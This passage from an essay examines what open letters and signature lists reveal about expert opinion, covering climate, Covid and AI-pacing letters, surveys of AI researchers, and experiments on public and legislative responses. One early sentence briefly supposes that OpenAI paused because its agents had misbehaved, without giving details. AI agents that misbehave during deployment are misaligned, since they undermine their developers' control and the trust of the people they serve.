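The releases do not prove that the companies ignored the essay. Much of the work on the new models probably came before it, and Amodei had said that progress would still seem fast. But almost any release schedule fits what he wrote, because he defined pacing as taking adequate time to make models safe and having outsiders confirm it, without saying how much time is adequate. A company could be as specific as the biologists of 1974 were by promising evaluators, for example, thirty business days with each new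 model instead of ten.

A delay would be better evidence of pacing than any essay. OpenAI reportedly paused for 11 days, and Anthropic reportedly put off a training run by six weeks, but both delays are far shorter than the year or two that Amodei wanted. Training runs also slip because of faulty code or a shortage of chips, so a delay counts as pacing only if the company, or preferably an evaluator, confirms that safety was the reason. If OpenAI paused because its agents had misbehaved, the pause was a response to that incident rather than to the statement.

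New contracts for computing power are even weaker evidence of whether a company has slowed down. A company that meant to slow down would still need chips to serve its customers, to run safety experiments, and to be ready in case a rival abandoned the slowdown. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) observed that other forces were still pushing for acceleration, and by 16 September *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026) was reporting disagreement over a coordinated slowdown. To tell whether a company has slowed down, an outsider would need to know how it divides its chips between building new models and everything else. Anthropic lists computing and training information among the things it can't make public, so for now only its evaluators can find out.

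## What a list of signatures shows about expert opinion

The July 2026 statement, with 1,171 names, and Szilard's petition, with 70, both came without a count of the people who read the text and refused to sign. A pollster questions a random sample of a group and reports every answer, whereas the organiser of a letter collects only the names of people who agree with it. Farrington Daniels could calculate the share of respondents who held each view in his 1945 poll, but organisers of letters seldom have the total they would need to do this.

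The Oregon Petition shows why a signature count is hard to interpret without knowing how many people could have signed. Frederick Seitz, the physicist who had led the scientists supporting Star Wars, launched it in 1998 to urge the United States to reject the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. The organisers claim that more than 31,000 American scientists signed. Jim Prall, who catalogued such documents in *Climate petitions and open letters*, found that the list gives names and degrees but no employer or field, and that very few of the people he looked up had published research on climate. Anyone with a bachelor's degree in a science could sign, and more than ten million Americans had one, so the signers were about 0.3 per cent of those eligible. That percentage doesn't measure doubt about climate change, since most of the ten million probably never received a card to send back.

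Some names on signature lists are wrong. According to *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, 12 of the 105 people listed on the Leipzig Declaration of 1995, which disputed the scientific consensus on climate change, denied signing it.

### What the signers had read and believed

Even when every name is real, the signers may not agree with the text, and people who agree may not sign. In March 2019 three researchers published a comment in *Nature* urging scientists to abandon "statistical significance", the convention of treating a result as real if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 per cent of the time. They recruited 854 scientists as signatories by email, on Twitter and through the blog of the statistician Andrew Gelman. In *Abandon / Retire Statistical Significance* (2019), Gelman recommended signing but added that he fully respected people who don't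 like to sign petitions. Readers who agreed with him about statistics but disliked signing petitions would not appear on the list.

Two weeks after publication, Tom Hardwicke and John Ioannidis, who study how scientists do research, emailed the signers an anonymous survey. *Petitions in scientific argumentation* (Hardwicke and Ioannidis, 2019) reports that 248 of the 854 replied, or 29 per cent. About three quarters of them had asked for the draft and read it before signing, and 17 per cent had signed based on a short summary. Only 15 per cent agreed with every word, though another 78 per cent agreed with most of it.

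Respondents disagreed about the main demand as well as the details. The comment called for the change across all of science, but only 38 per cent of respondents thought it appropriate for every field. Another 50 per cent thought it right for their own field and perhaps some others. A reader who took the 854 signatures as support for the full demand would have been wrong about most respondents.

Hardwicke and Ioannidis also asked signers what they had expected their signatures to achieve. Respondents could choose several answers. Eighty-three per cent said that signing would draw attention to the argument, and 31 per cent said that it would make the argument more convincing.

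The respondents may not be typical. Enthusiasts may be overrepresented if they replied to show their support, or underrepresented if they ignored the survey as a nuisance. Ioannidis had publicly opposed abandoning statistical significance, so he had a motive to find the signers confused. But the questions and data are public, and he and Hardwicke registered their plan before seeing any answers.

### Sorting climate scientists by their signatures

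*Expert Credibility in Climate Change* (Anderegg, Prall and colleagues, 2010) used signatures to classify scientists rather than to measure how common each view was. It covered 1,372 researchers who had taken a public position. The 903 in the "convinced" group had helped to write the physical-science volume of the 2007 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) or had signed one of four letters supporting its conclusions. The 472 in the "unconvinced" group had signed sceptical statements. Only three researchers were in both groups, and two of them had signed a statement by mistake.

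About a third of these researchers doubted that humans had caused most of the recent warming, but they had generally published less on climate than the others. About 80 per cent of the unconvinced group had fewer than 20 climate publications, compared with about 10 per cent of the convinced. Only one of the 50 researchers with the most climate publications was unconvinced.

Critics objected that reviewers might have kept sceptics out of the journals, which would make publication counts unfair. Anderegg and his co-authors replied that they had taken their figures from Google Scholar, which includes journals friendly to sceptics. They also cited a survey of 3,146 earth scientists by Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman, in which 97 per cent of actively publishing climate specialists agreed that human activity was a significant factor. That percentage comes from only 77 specialists, but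 Doran and Kendall Zimmerman identified them by a different method, so the agreement between the studies gives some support to both.

Most letters don't show how many people could have signed, but the Anderegg team's defence gives that total for one group, the 619 IPCC contributors. Of these, 117 had signed one of the letters supporting the IPCC's conclusions and one had signed a sceptical statement. About 500 had signed neither, although nearly all of them presumably accepted the conclusions of a report they had helped to write. Anderegg and colleagues suggest that some did not sign because their employers forbid it, and others because they refuse on principle to sign public statements. So even in a group that largely agreed, fewer than one in five signed, and a missing name is little evidence of what a scientist thinks.

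Gavin and Eric, two climate scientists who discussed the study on the website RealClimate, noted that research of this kind often relies on indirect data because so few scientists answer surveys, and that such data "may or may not be useful" for measuring a consensus. Signatures do show where a known person stands. The sceptics on the list had signed sceptical statements, and the team learned something by looking at who they were. But the number of signatures does not measure what share of the field agrees.

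### The two Covid letters of 2020

In October 2020 two groups of scientists published rival letters about Covid-19. The Great Barrington Declaration asked governments to let people at low risk resume normal life and build up immunity while protecting the vulnerable. The John Snow Memorandum called this approach "a dangerous fallacy unsupported by scientific evidence", as Times Higher Education's *Are open letters an appropriate channel for scientific debate?* reports.

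Hundreds of thousands of people signed the Great Barrington Declaration, and about 7,000 signed the John Snow Memorandum. These totals don't show how epidemiologists were divided, because most of the declaration's signers were members of the public. Sky News also found the fake name "Dr Johnny Bananas" among the declaration's listed medical experts.

In *Citation impact and social media visibility*, Ioannidis (2022) looked up the 47 key signers of the declaration and the 34 of the memorandum in a citation database. He counted signers as top-cited if they ranked in about the top 2 per cent of their field, over their career or in a single recent year. The shares were almost identical, at 45 per cent (21 of 47) for the declaration and 44 per cent (15 of 34) for the memorandum. The groups differed far more on Twitter. In April 2021, all 34 of the memorandum's key signers had personal accounts,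 but only 19 of the declaration's 47 did. Ten of the memorandum's key signers had more than 50,000 followers, compared with three of the declaration's. Ioannidis suggested that this visibility might have made the memorandum look like the dominant view.

Gelman correctly objected, in a mocking post called *The epidemiologists and the Kardashians* (2022), that the expertise of the signers doesn't show what experts in general think. Even if 90 per cent of epidemiologists had opposed the declaration, its organisers could have found 21 highly cited scientists to sign it, because there are thousands of such scientists across all fields. The study gives some evidence against the charge, common at the time, that only cranks signed, but none about whether the declaration was a minority view, which was the question Ioannidis set out to answer. He was not a neutral judge either, since he had criticised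 lockdowns and had worked on a Covid study with Jay Bhattacharya, who wrote the declaration with two others.

### Can signatures settle a scientific question?

Ioannidis had already argued that scientists should stop using petitions for this purpose. Ioannidis (2020), in *Scientific petitions and open letters in the covid-19 era*, accepts them on ethical and social questions, where every citizen has a right to a say. But a claim does not become true because many scientists sign it, and he considers it a fallacy to argue as if it did. He has several further complaints:

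- a few paragraphs cannot express the doubts that honest researchers have
- junior staff may sign because their professor did
- signers rarely disclose conflicts of interest, as a journal would require them to
- the public may lose trust in science if a confidently signed claim turns out to be wrong

The pressure on junior staff matters most for anyone reading a list, because it adds names without adding believers.

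In written replies to the 2019 survey, some people who signed the statistics comment said they were frustrated that decades of published argument had changed little. They saw the misuse of statistics as a cultural and political problem and thought a petition was a fair way to address it. Gelman argued in an editorial published with the survey that scientists who recommend changes in practice are at best acting as social scientists. The comment's three authors told Hardwicke and Ioannidis that they did not consider it a petition.

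This seems right for demands about how people should behave. The Covid letters are harder to classify because they mixed a scientific question, how many people would die if infection spread among the young, with an ethical one, how much the young should give up for the old. The memorandum also had a practical purpose. If the declaration had gone unanswered, readers might have taken its list of signatures for the view of the whole profession.

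Open letters can also look like research findings to outsiders because scientists draft and endorse them somewhat as they would a paper. For *Conflating Scholarly and Science Communication Practices* (2020), Carin Graminius studied nine open letters on climate change and interviewed 13 of the people behind them. She found that the letters mixed the habits of academic publishing with those of public outreach. Her interviews were with people who produced the letters, so they help explain how such letters come about but not what the other signers believed.

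Calling an appeal to expert agreement a fallacy goes too far for readers who can't judge the evidence themselves. If 97 per cent of oncologists favour a treatment, a patient has good reason to take it, as the Anderegg team pointed out. But the number of names under a letter doesn't show what share of the profession agrees with it.

### AI letters beside surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project, runs the largest regular survey of AI researchers and had completed four rounds by 2024, according to its *FAQ*. In the autumn of 2023, a few months after the pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction, it surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, so a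 minority must have given much higher figures.

About 70 per cent of the researchers in that survey also wanted safety research to get more priority. The signers of the extinction statement therefore held views close to the field's, since someone who sees a 5 per cent chance of extinction can easily think it deserves priority. The researchers were more divided on the pace of progress, which the pause letter's 30,000 signatures could not show. About 35 per cent thought slower progress would be better for humanity, about 38 per cent preferred faster progress, and the rest favoured the current speed.

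People refuse to take part in surveys too, but readers of a survey know roughly how many refused and can allow for it, unlike readers of a letter. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers and 2,778 took part, about one in seven. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, read the questions and declined because he thought they assumed the viewpoint of people who fear extinction.

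The wording of a question also affects the answers. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their worries. The team concluded that existential threats were not what concerned most of them. This can be consistent with the results of a survey that asks for the probability of extinction, since a researcher may answer 5 per cent there and still think first of disinformation when nobody mentions extinction.

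People who choose to take part can give very different answers from a field as a whole. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of the AI Impacts question to people attending an event on the subject at Harvard. Their median answer beforehand was around 50 per cent, ten times the figure for AI researchers. The paper attributes the gap partly to self-selection, and also to changes in wording and the two years of AI progress in between. People who sign an open letter select themselves in much the same way as people who attend a talk.

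Expert opinion seems to have shifted towards slower AI development since 2023. Tech Brew (2025) reported a survey of AI researchers in which four in ten said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29 per cent said it should. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that, in the newest survey, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. The three surveys asked different questions, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of the change. The latest figure also combines people who want to slow down with people who want to stop. Still, a minority of the field probably agreed with the pause letter in 2023, while a majority may well have agreed with the July 2026 statement.

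### How much one signature should change a reader's mind

Suppose 300 of the 1,000 researchers in a field are seriously worried about some danger. Thirty per cent of them sign a letter about it, and so do 5 per cent of the others, perhaps as a favour to a friend. The letter has 125 signatures, 72 per cent of them from worried researchers. If signing brought a benefit, such as press attention or the approval of a head of department, 60 per cent of the worried researchers and 45 per cent of the others might sign. The letter would then have 495 signatures, but only about 36 per cent would come from worried researchers.

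| | Signing brings no benefit | Signing brings a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Worried researchers who sign | 90 of 300 | 180 of 300 |
| Other researchers who sign | 35 of 700 | 315 of 700 |
| Total signatures | 125 | 495 |
| Share of signers who are worried | 72% | 36% |

Before seeing the list, a reader should put the chance that any given researcher is worried at 30 per cent. A signature raises that chance to 72 per cent if signing brings the researcher no benefit, but only to 36 per cent if it does. The letter that benefits its signers has four times as many names, but each name is much weaker evidence that the signer is worried.

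How strongly a signature indicates worry depends on the ratio between the two signing rates. Worried researchers are six times as likely to sign as the others when signing brings no benefit (30 divided by 5), but only a third more likely when it does (60 divided by 45).

A reader can't tell from the total how many researchers are worried either. The 1,000 researchers would produce the same 125 signatures if 100 were worried, and 80 per cent of them signed along with 5 per cent of the rest. They would also produce 125 if 600 were worried, and 20 per cent of them signed along with 1.25 per cent of the rest.

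In both cases, not signing is weak evidence that a researcher isn't worried. When there is no benefit to signing, 210 of the 875 researchers who don't sign are worried. That is 24 per cent, not much below the 30 per cent in the whole field.

### Signing a demand that will fail

Almost none of the pause-letter signers Struckman and Kupiec questioned had much hope of a pause, which makes it harder to tell whether they would have accepted one.

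Suppose a six-month pause would cost a researcher $50,000 in lost pay, and being heard on the subject is worth $500 to her. If she cares about nothing else, she should sign as long as her name raises the chance of a pause by less than one percentage point. On a list of thousands, it raises the chance by far less than that. She would sign whether the pause would cost her $50,000 or nothing, so her signature shows that she wants to be heard but almost nothing about whether she would accept the lost pay in exchange for a pause.

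The expected cost of signing is higher for someone whose consent the demand needs. If the head of a leading laboratory could raise the chance of a pause by ten percentage points, signing would have an expected cost of $5,000 on the same figures, and far more on realistic ones. That is why it mattered that the heads of the leading laboratories did not sign the pause letter, and why the biologists' signatures in 1974 meant more than most.

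When signers can meet a demand on their own, readers can check whether they do. Hardwicke and Ioannidis drew a random sample of 100 signers of the statistics comment and found that 55 had used statistical inference in their latest quantitative paper of 2018. Of those 55 papers, 43 contained the phrase the signers wanted to retire, or something close to it. This is only suggestive, because the papers came out before the comment, and editors or reviewers may have insisted on the usual language. Papers published after 2019 would be a fairer test.

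### Questions to ask of any letter

A reader can judge most lists by asking:

- How many people did the organisers approach, and how many refused?
- Who was allowed to sign, and did anyone check the names?
- How many of the signers work on the question the letter is about?
- Does the text make one claim or many, and which of them would every signer defend?
- What would signing have cost, or brought, a person who did not believe the text?
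- Did the signers expect to get what they asked for, and what would they have lost if they had?
- Which obvious people are missing, and have they explained why?
- Has anyone put the same question to a random sample of the field?

Organisers could easily answer the first question by publishing the number of invitations they sent, though the number might embarrass them. If the answer to the last question is yes and a fair share of the sample replied, the survey is the better guide to what the field thinks. The letter still shows what particular people were willing to say in public.

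## How the public and legislators respond to scientists' appeals

Organisers of open letters usually hope to influence people who will never sign, such as voters and members of parliament. Graminius interviewed people who write letters, but learning how readers react requires experiments that randomly assign some people to see an appeal and others to see something else. Few studies have tested a letter with a list of signers this way. Most of the evidence concerns similar acts, such as a scientist backing a protest or a journal endorsing a candidate.

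### A scientist's name on a protest

*Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) describes an experiment in which 2,856 American adults read a newspaper article about a protest against offshore oil drilling in October 2024. In one version, only ordinary citizens protested. In another, an environmental scientist called Dr Alex Fraser endorsed the protest without taking part, and in a third he joined it. The protest was either a legal march or an act of civil disobedience that ended in arrests.

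The researchers expected support for the cause to be lowest when no scientist was involved, higher when a scientist endorsed the protest and highest when he joined it. But the data were about 44 times more likely if the scientist had no effect on people's views on drilling than if that prediction was right. The scientist also made no difference to how much of a possible $100 bonus participants chose to give to an environmental group. Trust in environmental scientists in general did not change. The form of the protest mattered much more than the scientist's involvement, and people supported the activists more when they marched legally.

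This is fairly close to what a signature does, which is to add an expert's name to a demand that others are already making. But opinions on drilling follow party lines, and few people are likely to change them after one article. The experiment could also have missed a small effect, because the researchers chose the sample size to have a good chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary). On a question that divides people evenly, a shift of 0.05 standard deviations would move about 2 per cent of them from one side to the other. That is about five million American adults, a change campaigners would welcome.

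### What taking sides does to trust

Scientists often worry that speaking out will reduce the public's trust in them. The clearest evidence for this comes from the journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden for president in 2020, a much more partisan act than signing a letter about bombs or AI. For *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) recruited 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021. Half of them read a summary of the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design.

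Reading about the endorsement lowered Trump supporters' confidence in how well informed *Nature* was by 0.85 standard deviations. That is more than twice the gap between Trump and Biden supporters in the control group, who had not read about it. Zhang also offered everyone articles about how well vaccines worked against new Covid variants. About 37 per cent of Trump supporters in the control group asked for the one from *Nature*, compared with about 23 per cent of those who had read about the endorsement. Biden supporters' trust rose only slightly, and hardly anyone changed their mind about which candidate was more competent.

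The endorsement also reduced Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations, though this result is less certain. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024), in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, reran the analysis and confirmed the loss of trust in *Nature*, but found weaker evidence of a loss of trust in scientists as a whole.

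Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely reacted two to three times as strongly as those who were sure that *Nature* had made one. Zhang takes this as a sign that readers were learning something new about the journal, not just annoyed at being reminded of politics. If so, a letter should do the least damage when readers already know where its signers stand, but those readers will also learn less from it.

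Scientists seem to risk less credibility by backing a policy than by backing a candidate. In a 2017 experiment that PsyPost describes, a representative sample of American adults read different statements by a climate scientist. The scientist lost credibility only when calling for more nuclear power plants, not when calling for action on climate change or for limits on emissions from coal power plants. This suggests that readers object to particular demands more than to scientists making demands.

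Dablander and colleagues may have missed one kind of damage to scientists' credibility, because none of their participants read about a scientist who stayed out of politics. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* includes that comparison. In its second experiment, 636 people read profiles of climate scientists and rated one who took part in civil disobedience as less competent and more hypocritical than one who only taught and did research. In the first, with 491 people, conventional activism carried a slight penalty of the same kind but did not make the scientist less persuasive. Signing a letter is milder than either form of activism, so any penalty for it is probably small.

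### Naming the research behind an appeal

Letters often refer to published research. In April 2016 an American advocacy group that works on scientific issues let researchers test whether such references help. It emailed its members asking them to support a proposed federal rule on safety at chemical plants. One version mentioned no studies, another referred to "peer reviewed scientific studies", and a third also named a public health journal. The researchers counted how many people who opened the email clicked a button marked "Take Action".

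| Version of the email | Activists who clicked | Experts who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of studies | 22.8% | 19.7% |
| Peer-reviewed studies | 22.4% | 17.5% |
| Peer-reviewed studies, with a journal named | 23.6% | 15.7% |

The experts were scientists, engineers, health professionals and others whose qualifications the group had checked, and about 2,000 of them opened each version. They clicked about a fifth less often when the version named the journal. They may have thought one journal title was weak support for a policy, or left to look for the study and forgotten to click the button.

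The gain among activists may not be real. Fewer of them opened the version that named the journal, perhaps because spam filters caught it, so those who did may have been keener than average. That version produced 6,901 clicks, compared with 7,519 for the version without studies. If the group sent both versions to equal numbers of activists, naming the journal reduced clicks by about 600.

These numbers don't apply directly to open letters, because everyone on both lists already supported the group. But they do point to a risk for organisers who want both many signatures and the respect of specialists, since a reference that impresses supporters may put experts off.

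### Warnings about AI

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing.

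The catastrophe headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not make people think AI less capable of causing present harms. Only the second experiment gave any sign that the headlines distracted people from present harms, with people rating the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and the third and largest experiment did not reproduce it.

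Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe. One alarming sentence will probably not make extinction the public's main worry. The headlines did not list signers, so the experiments can't show whether Geoffrey Hinton's name would have made a difference.

Boston College's *Mobilizing action* describes four tests from 2026 by Anandita Sabherwal, Gregg Sparkman and colleagues, with about 55,000 people in all. In two of them, participants chose between policies or products, including AI policies, that differed in who supported and opposed them. Support from scientists and from ordinary citizens influenced people more than the views of government or companies, and joint support from scientists and citizens still worked when government and companies were opposed. According to BSPL, Sabherwal's laboratory at Princeton, more than 50,000 of the participants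 were social media users in a field study of an advertisement for energy-saving appliances. The findings on AI therefore come from about 5,000 people at most.

If the result holds for letters, executives' signatures add less than the signers' fame suggests. The Future of Life Institute may have taken a better approach in October 2025, when it published a poll of Americans alongside scientists' signatures.

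Focus groups suggest the same, though they are weaker evidence because they have no control group. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did not convince conservatives. The message that worked with both conservatives and liberals began with present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, then turned to the hacking of Hugging Face, and then to future dangers. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the weakest theme. They are campaigners looking for messages that mobilise people, and warnings that fail to do so may still be true.

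According to *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists*, Americans view AI researchers more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, but their opinions of AI researchers divide less along party lines. AI researchers may therefore have less trust to lose than *Nature* had, and be less likely to lose it among one party's voters.

Many readers think a list of signatures shows how many experts agree, and some researchers have tested the effect of statements about expert agreement. In an experiment with 10,527 people in 27 countries, a message that scientists agree that humans are causing climate change corrected mistaken ideas about the level of agreement by 0.47 standard deviations. It strengthened belief in climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations and did not directly increase support for public action. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public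 Support for Socially Good AI* describes a similar pattern in two experiments on beneficial uses of AI, where the message raised support for research only indirectly, by changing how much agreement people thought there was. A letter doesn't give the percentage of experts who agree, so its effect on support is probably smaller.

This evidence could understate the effect of appeals if people act without changing their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Tappin, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in which chatbots changed people's attitudes and persuaded them to sign real petitions or donate money. The effects on attitudes and on actions were unrelated, so a letter that doesn't change opinion polls might still bring in volunteers or donations.

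### Polls after the letters

On 3 April 2023, five days after the pause letter came out, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Sixty-nine per cent supported it and 13 per cent opposed it. But YouGov began the question by telling them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter citing "profound risks to society and humanity", and gave no argument against a pause.

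The firm also tried several wordings in another poll that spring. Support was 58 per cent when the question gave no context and no higher than 61 per cent in any version, including one that mentioned the thousand signers. So mentioning the letter seems to have added three points at most. The two polls differed by more than that, which shows how much a result can depend on who answers.

The one-sentence statement on extinction produced an even wider range, because pollsters could simply ask people whether they agreed with it.

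| Who answered | Agreed with the statement |
|---|---|
| American voters, 2023 | 70% |
| American adults, 2023 | 59% |
| Harvard undergraduates, 2024 | About 40% |
| People attending a Harvard talk on AI risk, before it began | 93% |

After the talk, agreement in the last group rose to 96 per cent, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73 to 85 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The group had only 89 people, and there was no control group. Among Americans who disagreed with the statement in a follow-up survey, the most common reason was that other problems were more pressing. Fewer disagreed because they rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction.

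None of these figures measures what the letters changed, because most of the people who agreed may already have held that view. Polling before and after a letter would help only a little. If a fifth of adults hear about a letter and support for a pause rises by ten percentage points among them, support in the whole country rises by two points. With 2,000 people in each poll, chance alone can produce a difference of three points.

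The polls around the 2025 letters also have a timing problem. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that three quarters of 2,000 adults wanted strong regulation of AI. The interviews ended on 5 October, more than two weeks before the institute published its statement on superintelligence, so respondents can't have been reacting to it. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults from 7 to 16 October, about two weeks after the call for red lines. Of these, 48.6 per cent thought AI was very or extremely risky for society, but the survey can't separate the effect of the call from the effect of everything else they had read about AI.

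Public opinion of AI has since worsened. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) cites an NBC News poll from March in which only 26 per cent of voters viewed AI positively. Executives' warnings may be one reason, but AI was also improving quickly and an election was approaching.

### What moves legislators

Legislators know that most voters will never ask them about a scientists' letter, so they may react differently from the public. The best experiments concern messages from constituents. For *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole randomly chose which Michigan legislators would get phone calls from constituents in favour of an anti-bullying bill. The calls raised a legislator's probability of supporting the bill by about 12 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise because Michigan has only 148 legislators, but the effect is on real votes.

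For their 2011 paper *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled New Mexico residents about a spending proposal and sent half the members of the state's House of Representatives the results for their own districts. Those members then voted more in line with opinion in their districts than the other members did.

In both states, legislators learned what their own voters wanted, which they rarely learn from scientists' letters. The 1,171 signers of the July 2026 statement on pacing AI average fewer than three per congressional district, and because most work for a handful of companies, many districts probably have none. Legislators can still learn about AI from such a letter, but it gives them little reason to fear losing the next election.

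In *The Advantage of Disadvantage* (2022), LaGina Gause argues that legislators can infer that protesters with little money or free time care a great deal, because protesting is harder for them. She compared protests in the 1990s with later votes in the US House of Representatives and found that members were more likely to support the demands of groups with few resources than those of better-off groups. By the same reasoning, an online signature should move legislators very little, because signing takes so little effort. However, the protests were not randomly assigned, and poorer groups may have protested on subjects where Congress was already inclined to act.

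Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave, in *Demonstrating Power* (2017), showed Belgian politicians television news items about a demonstration, varying the number of protesters, how far they agreed with each other, how committed they were and how respectable they seemed. The number of protesters and their agreement had more effect than their commitment or respectability on how important the politicians thought the issue was, what position they took and what they intended to do. A short open letter with many signatures shows both numbers and agreement, though a politician who knows how little effort signing takes may discount the number.

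### Changes in what officials feel able to say

Organisers of the AI letters mainly hoped to make certain worries respectable. An experiment that shows a letter to some officials and not to others is badly suited to detecting that effect, because the officials talk to each other.

Suppose ten legislators privately worry about AI, but none has said so in public. The first would speak once a famous scientist had, the second once one colleague had, the third once two had, and so on. If a letter by famous scientists reaches all ten, they all end up speaking, although none has changed their opinion.

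Suppose a researcher shows the letter to only five of them, chosen at random. If the first legislator is among the five, he speaks and the other nine follow, including those who never saw the letter. If he isn't, nobody speaks. Either way, the legislators who saw the letter behave the same as those who didn't, so the researcher concludes that it had no effect. A survey of their private opinions would also miss the change.

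Researchers could avoid this problem by showing the letter to some whole legislatures and not to others, but a letter reported in newspapers around the world reaches them all. They could also ask the same officials every year what they would feel able to say in public and how they think their colleagues would react. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) uses surveys from 2022 and 2023, but a change between those years could be due to ChatGPT as easily as to a letter. Slow changes of this kind may be the most important effect of letters, and so far the evidence for them is mainly the recollections of people who were there, many of whom had signed.
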